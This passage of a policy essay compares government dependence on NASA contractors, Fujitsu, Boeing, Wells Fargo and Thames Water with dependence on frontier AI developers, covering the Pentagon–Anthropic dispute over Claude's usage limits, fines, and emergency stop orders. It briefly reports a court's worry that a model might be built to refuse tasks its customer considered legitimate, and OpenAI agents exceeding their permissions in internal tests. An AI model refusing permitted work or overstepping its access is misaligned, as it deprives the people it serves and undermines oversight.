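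Keeping a second supplier cost NASA extra. It agreed to pay Boeing $287 million more than the fixed prices in its contract, and the inspector general considered $187 million of this unnecessary. Several officials told him they had wanted to make sure Boeing stayed in the programme. In 2022 NASA bought eight more missions from SpaceX without competition. The last five cost $1.4 billion, or about $70 million a seat, up from the earlier estimate of $55 million, partly because of inflation.

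When Boeing finally flew a crew in 2024, thrusters failed on the way to the space station. NASA brought the spacecraft back empty, and the two astronauts came home with SpaceX after nine months instead of about a week. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the company would begin retiring the spacecraft NASA depended on, then withdrew the threat within hours.

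NASA was still right to fund two companies. Boeing looked like the safer choice in 2014 and received the larger contract. If NASA had picked only Boeing, it would have depended on Russia to launch its astronauts for at least another four years.

### Records, alternatives and exit

The British defence rules give officials a legal right to see a contractor's actual costs, whereas the Post Office had to ask for Horizon's transaction records and rarely had a reason to pay for them. An AI regulator's right to see what a developer's agents have done should therefore carry no quota or fee. Officials should also be able to search the records themselves, because a company that chooses which ones to send can accidentally omit important ones.

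A second supplier is an alternative only once it can do the job. NASA had two contracts from 2014 but only one working American spacecraft from 2020. A government office that relies on one AI model could keep an alternative ready by regularly sending part of its real work to a competitor's model. This costs money every month, and managers will be tempted to cut the spending when the main supplier is doing well.

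A customer has to plan how it would leave a supplier before a dispute starts. Fujitsu held much of the knowledge of how Horizon worked, which made every attempt to replace the system slower and riskier. An AI customer can avoid some of this by keeping its own list of the tasks that depend on a model, copies of the instructions it has written for the model, and test questions with known good answers. It could then find out within days what a new model gets wrong.

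The customer also has to decide on renewal early enough for a refusal to be credible. If a replacement is expected to take a year but such projects usually take twice as long as planned, the customer must decide two years before the contract ends. The Post Office extended its contract a year at a time, but it couldn't have built a new system in a year, so it had no real choice at each renewal.

### Where the comparison fails

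An AI regulator usually isn't the developer's customer, so it can't withhold payment. The Ministry of Defence can refuse to pay for a cost it considers unreasonable, and NASA could hold back money until a company reached its next milestone. A regulator gets its powers from legislation rather than negotiation, so it can order a developer to do something only if the law allows it, but it can also bind developers that would never have agreed to its terms.

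An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't the developer's customers. Horizon resembles AI in this respect more than the other two cases do. The sub-postmasters had no contract with Fujitsu. Its customer, the Post Office, recovered the supposed losses from them, so false shortfalls cost the Post Office little and it had a weak incentive to look for faults. Officials who oversee AI developers should therefore take complaints directly from outsiders.

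Frontier models also change faster than spacecraft. NASA certified SpaceX's spacecraft once and then reviewed modifications to it, whereas a certificate for a frontier model would be out of date within months.

A government can often take over a failed public service. When the company running trains on Britain's East Coast line couldn't meet its commitments in 2018, the state took over, and the same staff kept running the same trains. Officials who took over a frontier AI developer could probably keep an existing model running for a while, but they would struggle to build its successor, or even repair a serious flaw, if the researchers left for competitors.

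Frontier AI developers compete with one another and sell across borders. A submarine builder can spend an extra six months on safety checks without losing the order to a rival, but an AI developer that waits six months might lose many of its customers, some of them to companies in China that an American regulator can't reach. Competition therefore makes a developer easier to replace but also gives it more reason to hurry. A national regulator may also be able to restrain only some of the companies that create the danger, a problem a town seldom has with its water supplier.

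Finally, contracts rely heavily on putting things right afterwards. Ferranti paid back its excess profit. Sub-postmasters have received more than £1 billion in compensation, although money can't give back years in prison, and some died before their convictions were overturned. Nobody could meaningfully compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and the damages could exceed the developer's assets. Lessons about refunds and penalties therefore apply less well to AI than lessons about early access to information.

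### When the government is the customer

The comparison holds best where a government itself depends on a developer's model. The clearest example is the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools were used in classified government work. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

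The facts of the dispute that followed come mostly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude's terms of use for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department argued that military decisions belong to the elected government and that no supplier should have a veto over them.

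The Defense Department and Anthropic were each vulnerable to the other. The department had built its work around a single company's product, Claude, and Anthropic wouldn't give up its limits on how Claude could be used. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the limits. He said that if it didn't, he might exclude the company as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Claude within six months.

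Replacing Claude proved slow. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report from March, says that the data company Palantir had used Claude to build parts of Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. One source said that Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*, an internal memo that month allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists" and gave priority to removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons.

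On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies and that Maven had moved months earlier. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cited sources who said that Claude was still in wide use at the end of September, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than a month after his deadline, the department announced that it had stopped using Claude.

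Those 220 days are a useful minimum for other government customers. The department badly wanted to leave, and it had a large budget and contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models can do similar work. But it was also fighting a war, which probably slowed it down. An ordinary agency with a two-year AI contract should plan on at least seven months to switch, so it should decide whether to renew well before the contract's last seven months.

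Michael has drawn the same lesson as NASA. He told reporters that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading model changes so often (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that Maven's users preferred the new models, though he had a strong incentive to say so. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the department's own platform, which doesn't let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

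The department had some protections that an AI regulator would want. According to evidence the government didn't rebut, Anthropic supplied a fixed copy of each model and couldn't afterwards see into it, alter it or switch it off. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before anyone used it. A customer that holds its own copy and decides when to replace it largely avoids the problem of a product that changes between reviews. Most customers don't have this protection, because they use a model on the developer's servers.

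### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two different laws to exclude it.

| Law the department used | Ruling | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10, on risks to national security systems | Unlawful (federal district court in California, 27 August 2026) | Designation cancelled, with a permanent injunction |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Lawful, by two votes to one (appeals court for the District of Columbia, 25 September 2026) | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

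In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, without notice or a hearing. The only explanation on record was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the government had already taken two of the three measures the memo was meant to justify. In it, he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, but two days later he emailed the company to say that the two sides were very close to a deal. The law requires officials to consider milder measures, and nothing in the record showed that they had. The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic kept a secret way into its models after delivery.

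The appeals court looked at a different danger. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered legitimate. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two courts' findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Judge Lin's finding about access concerns a model after delivery, while the appeals court considered how Anthropic builds the model beforehand. Testing before use reduces the second risk but can't rule out a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

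The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products. On 18 November the administration urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

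Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose its AI suppliers and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She objected to the wider penalties, especially Hegseth's order that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Ferranti and Fujitsu never faced anything similar. A government can be both a major customer and the authority that decides whom others may trade with, so a dispute over contract terms can threaten a supplier's whole business.

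The dispute also suggests that the buyer should not act as the safety regulator. The department wanted fewer limits on Claude because it had work for the model to do. It may have been right about those limits, but it had an interest in the outcome. If Congress creates a regulator for frontier AI, it should place the regulator outside the departments that depend most on the models and give it the right to see the terms of those departments' contracts for them.

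## How can a regulator penalise a developer that is hard to replace?

A developer that faces no penalty for breaking a safety rule can treat the rule as optional. A fine penalises the developer without interrupting customers' service, but it may be too small to change the developer's behaviour. Closing the company would be a serious penalty, but it would also harm everyone who relies on its models. Most of the useful penalties for a frontier developer fall between these two, and regulators of banks, aircraft and water have tried several.

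### When a fine is large enough

Gary Becker explained the economics of deterrence in "Crime and Punishment" (1968). A fine makes a breach unprofitable when

d × F > G

where d is the chance that officials detect the breach and make the penalty stick, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping some tests and has a 1 in 5 chance of being caught. The fine has to exceed $50 million.

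Anthropic's listing documents give a developer's income, with which current maximum fines can be compared. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts its 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion. This figure is more reliable than the quarterly ones, because American rules require an auditor to check only the annual accounts in a prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day.

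| Maximum fine | Amount for Anthropic | Time needed to earn it, at the third-quarter rate | Largest gain it deters if the chance of detection is 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | $200,000 |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $600,000 |
| EU, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours | $28 million |
| EU, based on 2026 revenue | At least $997 million | At least 5 days | At least $199 million |

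The last row counts only the first nine months of 2026, so the true maximum will be higher. The EU caps fines at 3 per cent of the previous year's revenue, which makes them weak penalties for a company growing this fast.

Even if officials catch every breach, New York's fines can't deter one worth more than $3 million to the developer, unless a court counts the same conduct as many violations. Under the EU's rules, a given fine would deter a gain four times as large if supervisors raised the chance of detection from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5.

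A developer could easily gain more from releasing a model early than it saves by skipping tests. If launching a week early raised Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent for that week, it would gain about $129 million. If the chance of detection were 1 in 5, a fine would have to exceed $645 million to deter this. The EU could have fined Anthropic at most $138 million in 2026, though it could impose a large enough fine in 2027.

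Much larger fines wouldn't necessarily ruin a frontier developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of pirated books. That was about a third of its revenue for the year, and the company kept growing.

However, no developer could pay a fine that matched the damage from a catastrophe. Anthropic had total assets of $147 billion in June 2026, so it couldn't pay for $1 trillion of damage. Its shares may be worth far more than its assets, but their value depends on future profits, which a catastrophe would probably destroy. Regulators therefore have to fine developers for the earlier breaches that make a catastrophe more likely, such as skipped tests or poor security.

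### Why closure is hard to threaten

A threat to close a developer works only if the developer believes that officials would carry it out. Suppose closure would cost the public $20 billion in lost services and remove a risk that officials value at $5 billion. Closure would then do more harm than good, and the developer knows this, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

Many companies already depend on frontier developers. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). A government that uses the same models has a further reason to hesitate before penalising their developers. The Defense Department took 220 days to stop using Claude even when it wanted to.

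Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, so any one of them could leave fairly quickly, although competitors may lack the computing power to take them all at once. Officials can credibly threaten to withdraw one model, as they showed with Fable 5 in June 2026, when customers could switch to older ones. A threat to shut down every model a company runs is much less credible.

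### A ladder of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator with only one drastic penalty will rarely dare to use it, so companies can get away with all but the most serious violations. They recommended a series of increasingly harsh penalties. Officials start with persuasion, then send a formal warning, impose a fine, prosecute, suspend the licence and finally revoke it. Officials move to harsher measures if the company resists and return to milder ones when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

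The mild steps work only because the company knows harsher ones can follow. The threat of the harshest step also becomes more believable, because by then the company has refused several chances to improve and officials have had time to prepare for its closure.

Starting with a warning and escalating one step at a time has two weaknesses when a breach could cause a catastrophe. Escalation takes time, and a developer may replace its best model within months. A warning is also a poor response to a breach that could kill thousands of people. Officials should be able to start with a stronger penalty when a breach is serious, and escalate step by step for other breaches.

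### The cap on Wells Fargo

Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, about three days' profit. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve imposed a more unusual penalty: it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its governance and risk controls and an outside firm had reviewed the changes.

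Under the cap, customers kept their accounts, and the bank could still make loans as old ones were repaid. But the penalty grew every year the bank failed to satisfy the Federal Reserve. JPMorgan Chase, its largest competitor, grew by about 70 per cent while the cap was in force. Unlike a fine, a cap on growth keeps costing the company money until it fixes the problem, and officials don't need to work out the right amount in advance.

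The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after more than seven years, when it concluded that the bank had met the conditions. By then the bank had rebuilt much of its risk management. The cap's contribution is hard to determine, because the bank was also under orders from other regulators and had hired a new chief executive in 2019. The bank had dropped the sales targets behind the false accounts in 2016, before the cap was imposed. The cap also didn't quickly stop other misconduct. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion, partly because it had continued to mishandle car loans under the cap.

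The cap also harmed outsiders by limiting the bank's lending, so the Federal Reserve loosened it in April 2020 to allow more loans to small businesses during the pandemic. An AI regulator would need a similar exception, for example to let a developer help hospitals during a cyberattack.

### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the model for 20 months from March 2019 and made Boeing change the flight-control software that had caused the crashes. The software change is the clearest safety gain in the Boeing case, and the FAA achieved it by grounding one model while the rest of the company kept working.

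The FAA also took back Boeing's authority to issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before it can fly. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In 2022 and again in 2025, it renewed Boeing's broader certification authority for only three years.

Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in mid-air because workers had failed to reinstall four bolts. The FAA, rather than Boeing, had issued the certificate for each new MAX since 2019, but its officials had not caught the fault. Inspecting a finished product is a weak substitute for watching how a company makes it. The FAA then put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and barred it from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month.

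| Date | Limit on monthly 737 MAX production |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 |
| October 2025 | 42 |
| March 2026 | 47 |

The dates come from Shepardson and Catchpole, in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker*. The limit's effect on safety is hard to isolate. Boeing built well under 38 a month for most of 2024, partly because of a strike, so the limit wasn't what held production down for much of that time. Boeing also changed its chief executive that year. By 2026 its factories may again have constrained production more than the limit did. CAPA's *Boeing taking 'longer than expected' to stabilise 737 MAX production rate* reports that the company expected to need several months to stabilise production at 47 a month.

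The FAA was more careful about evidence when it gave Boeing's certificate authority back. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA found similar production quality in both sets of weeks over eight months, and returned the full authority in July 2026. Alternating weeks is a clever way to test one company when there are few others to compare it with. But the same factory built all the aircraft, so the similar results show only that Boeing's inspectors were about as strict as the FAA's. Both groups might still miss a defect like the missing bolts.

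The FAA has not gone back to its old arrangements. The FAA (2026) wrote when it approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 that it had performed or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work, and that its inspectors would stay in Boeing's factories. It approved the MAX 10 in October. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that existing MAX aircraft must have extra protection against faulty sensor readings by October 2029. Airlines had ordered more than 1,500 MAX 10s and waited years for them, and such delays are one drawback of stricter certification.

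### Thames Water's unpaid fines

Thames Water supplies about 16 million people in and around London and has debts of about £20 billion. In May 2025 Ofwat, its economic regulator, fined it £122.7 million, £104.5 million for failures in its sewage business and £18.2 million for improper dividends. Ofwat also ordered it to produce plans for repairing the damage within six months and barred it from paying dividends without approval, according to Smart Water Magazine.

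The company couldn't easily pay, so Ofwat (2025) agreed that it could pay a fifth of what it owed, £24.5 million, by the end of September. The rest is due soon after the company restructures its finances or leaves special administration, a form of state-supervised insolvency. If neither happens, it is due by March 2030. Katz (2025) confirmed in *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025* that the company had paid the first part.

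Ofwat said that Thames Water and its investors, not customers, would pay the fines, according to the BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*. But the fines go to the Treasury, so the company can't spend that money on repairing sewers. The EFRA Committee calls this a "doom loop" in *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), and expects the company to incur more than £900 million in penalties over the next five years.

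Special administration is meant to make it unnecessary to close a water company. A court appoints an administrator who keeps the water running while the government looks for a new owner, and investors can lose their money. In principle, this makes the threat credible because it punishes the owners without cutting off customers. In practice, the law is so vague about poor performance that ministers would risk a court battle if they used it against a solvent company. Thames Water's owners and lenders could therefore discount the threat for as long as somebody kept lending to the company.

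Thames Water's lenders have used this position to bargain. On 1 December 2026 they offered £3.5 billion of new equity, a £6.4 billion debt write-off and a "golden share" that would let ministers veto a foreign takeover or a major sale of assets (Reuters, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). In return for a £1.47 billion repair fund, they want Ofwat to waive some performance penalties temporarily (LBC, *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*). Ofwat was still reviewing the offer.

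An independent commission on the water industry thought some relief from fines might be necessary to help a failing company recover. The MPs disagree, because the public would see it as a reward for failure. Using the money from fines for repairs makes sense if officials control the spending and investors still take a loss. Promising relief in advance is more dangerous, because other companies would learn that they can negotiate their fines once they are weak enough.

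There is little sign so far that the fines improved the service. The Environment Agency gave Thames Water two stars for 2023 and one, the lowest rating, for 2025, according to News Anyway's *Environment Secretary promises tougher action on water bosses* (2026). The drop doesn't prove that the fines failed, because Ofwat imposed them partway through 2025 and most of the money is still unpaid. The agency had also made its ratings stricter, according to Cook's *England's water companies post worst environmental score on record*. Companies across England and Wales have cut sewer flooding inside homes and businesses by 43 per cent in recent years, but this industry-wide trend isn't evidence that fining one company works.

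The EFRA Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) recommends quicker turnaround regimes and a real threat of special administration for repeated and serious failures, rather than ever larger fines.

### Intermediate sanctions for AI developers

An AI regulator could restrict a developer's growth, or the activity that went wrong, and leave existing customers alone.

| Measure | What it would restrict | What would keep running | Main difficulty |
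|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed safeguards | Unsafe ways of using a model | Nearly everything | Officials may choose the wrong safeguard |
| Outside monitor | Nothing directly | Everything | The monitor can only report |
| Limit on internal use | AI agents' access to the company's systems | Customers' service and work done by people | Officials need to see internal records |
| Limit on sales growth | Total use of the company's models | Existing use | New and growing customers have to look elsewhere |
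| Limit on training | Computing power spent on new frontier models | Models already in service | A long limit could end the company's place at the frontier |

A limit on training puts great pressure on the developer with little immediate harm to its customers. Customers could even benefit, because the developer could use the idle chips to serve them. The developer would still have to pay for its computing power, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Wells Fargo remained one of America's largest banks through seven years under an asset cap, but a frontier developer that couldn't train for seven months might fall behind every competitor, which would be almost as severe as closing it. Training limits should therefore last weeks rather than years. Officials would also have to approve any training needed to repair the fault, or the developer couldn't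 do what was required to have the limit lifted.

A ban on new customers might hardly slow a company like Anthropic, though it looks like the natural equivalent of Boeing's production cap. In its filing, the company reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold. If the two figures are comparable, customers it already had a year earlier account for about two-thirds of its revenue. A limit on the total computing power it sells would be harder to get round. The Federal Reserve took a similar approach with Wells Fargo, capping its assets rather than its number of accounts.

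Limits on internal use are best suited to the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal tests. If a developer's agents kept exceeding their permissions, officials could bar the agents from outside networks or require a person to approve certain actions. The FAA could give airlines three years to modify aircraft, but an AI developer would need a deadline of days, because its agents can repeat a mistake thousands of times in a week.

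It matters who hires an outside monitor. In 2024, Boeing accepted a plea deal under which an independent monitor would have overseen its safety and compliance for three years. A judge rejected the deal, and in a 2025 agreement the Justice Department instead accepted a consultant retained by Boeing. For an AI developer, the regulator should choose the monitor and the company should pay.

A regulator can penalise executives without interrupting the service. In 2020 a US bank regulator banned Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking for life, and he paid a $17.5 million penalty. British law now blocks bonuses for the heads of water companies with a one-star rating, such as Thames Water. The government concedes that some executives are still being rewarded despite poor performance, so a rule against bonuses has to cover other kinds of pay, which at an AI developer would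 include shares.

Whichever measure officials choose, they should state in advance what the developer must do to end it, such as pass a particular test or go 60 days without a serious breach.

### Stopping a developer within hours

Some dangers leave no time for a ladder. ARI would give a few named senior officials the power to halt a model's development, internal use or release, recall a model already in service, or order particular safeguards. An order would proceed as follows:

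1. It takes effect immediately.
2. It lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
3. If the government does ask, the order stays in force while the court decides on an accelerated timetable.
4. It lapses if the court hasn't ruled by the end of a fixed period.
5. To uphold it, the court must find substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. The ruling is then open to appeal.

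Under this procedure, the government would have had to defend its order against Fable 5 in court within three days, instead of leaving it in place for 18 days without explanation. ARI would also require developers to write their own stopping conditions into their safety frameworks. Officials should then rarely need the emergency power, since they could often hold a developer to its own conditions.

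If officials stop a safe model, customers lose a service and defenders may lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software, but if officials fail to stop a dangerous one, people may die. Stopping all of Anthropic's sales for three days would cost about $550 million at its third-quarter rate. The halt would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster. If customers lost twice what they pay, the chance would have to be more than about 1 in 900.

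By that arithmetic, officials should stop a model even on a small suspicion. ARI's legal test requires evidence that harm is imminent, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster hardly shows that, so a court could strike down some orders that were worth making. But if the arithmetic were enough on its own, officials could justify almost any order, since nobody can check whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. Losing some worthwhile orders is reasonable if it prevents that, as long as the first 72 hours don't depend on the evidence test.

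The three-day limit may be too short for testers to settle a technical dispute, so the government would probably ask for an extension in most cases. A dangerous model could also restart because a court missed the deadline. Congress would need to forbid officials from reissuing the same order every 72 hours without new evidence.

The harm from a mistaken order depends heavily on how much activity it stops. An order to take AI agents off a developer's internal network for three days would barely affect customers, so officials could reasonably issue it on weaker evidence than they would need to recall a model that millions of people use.
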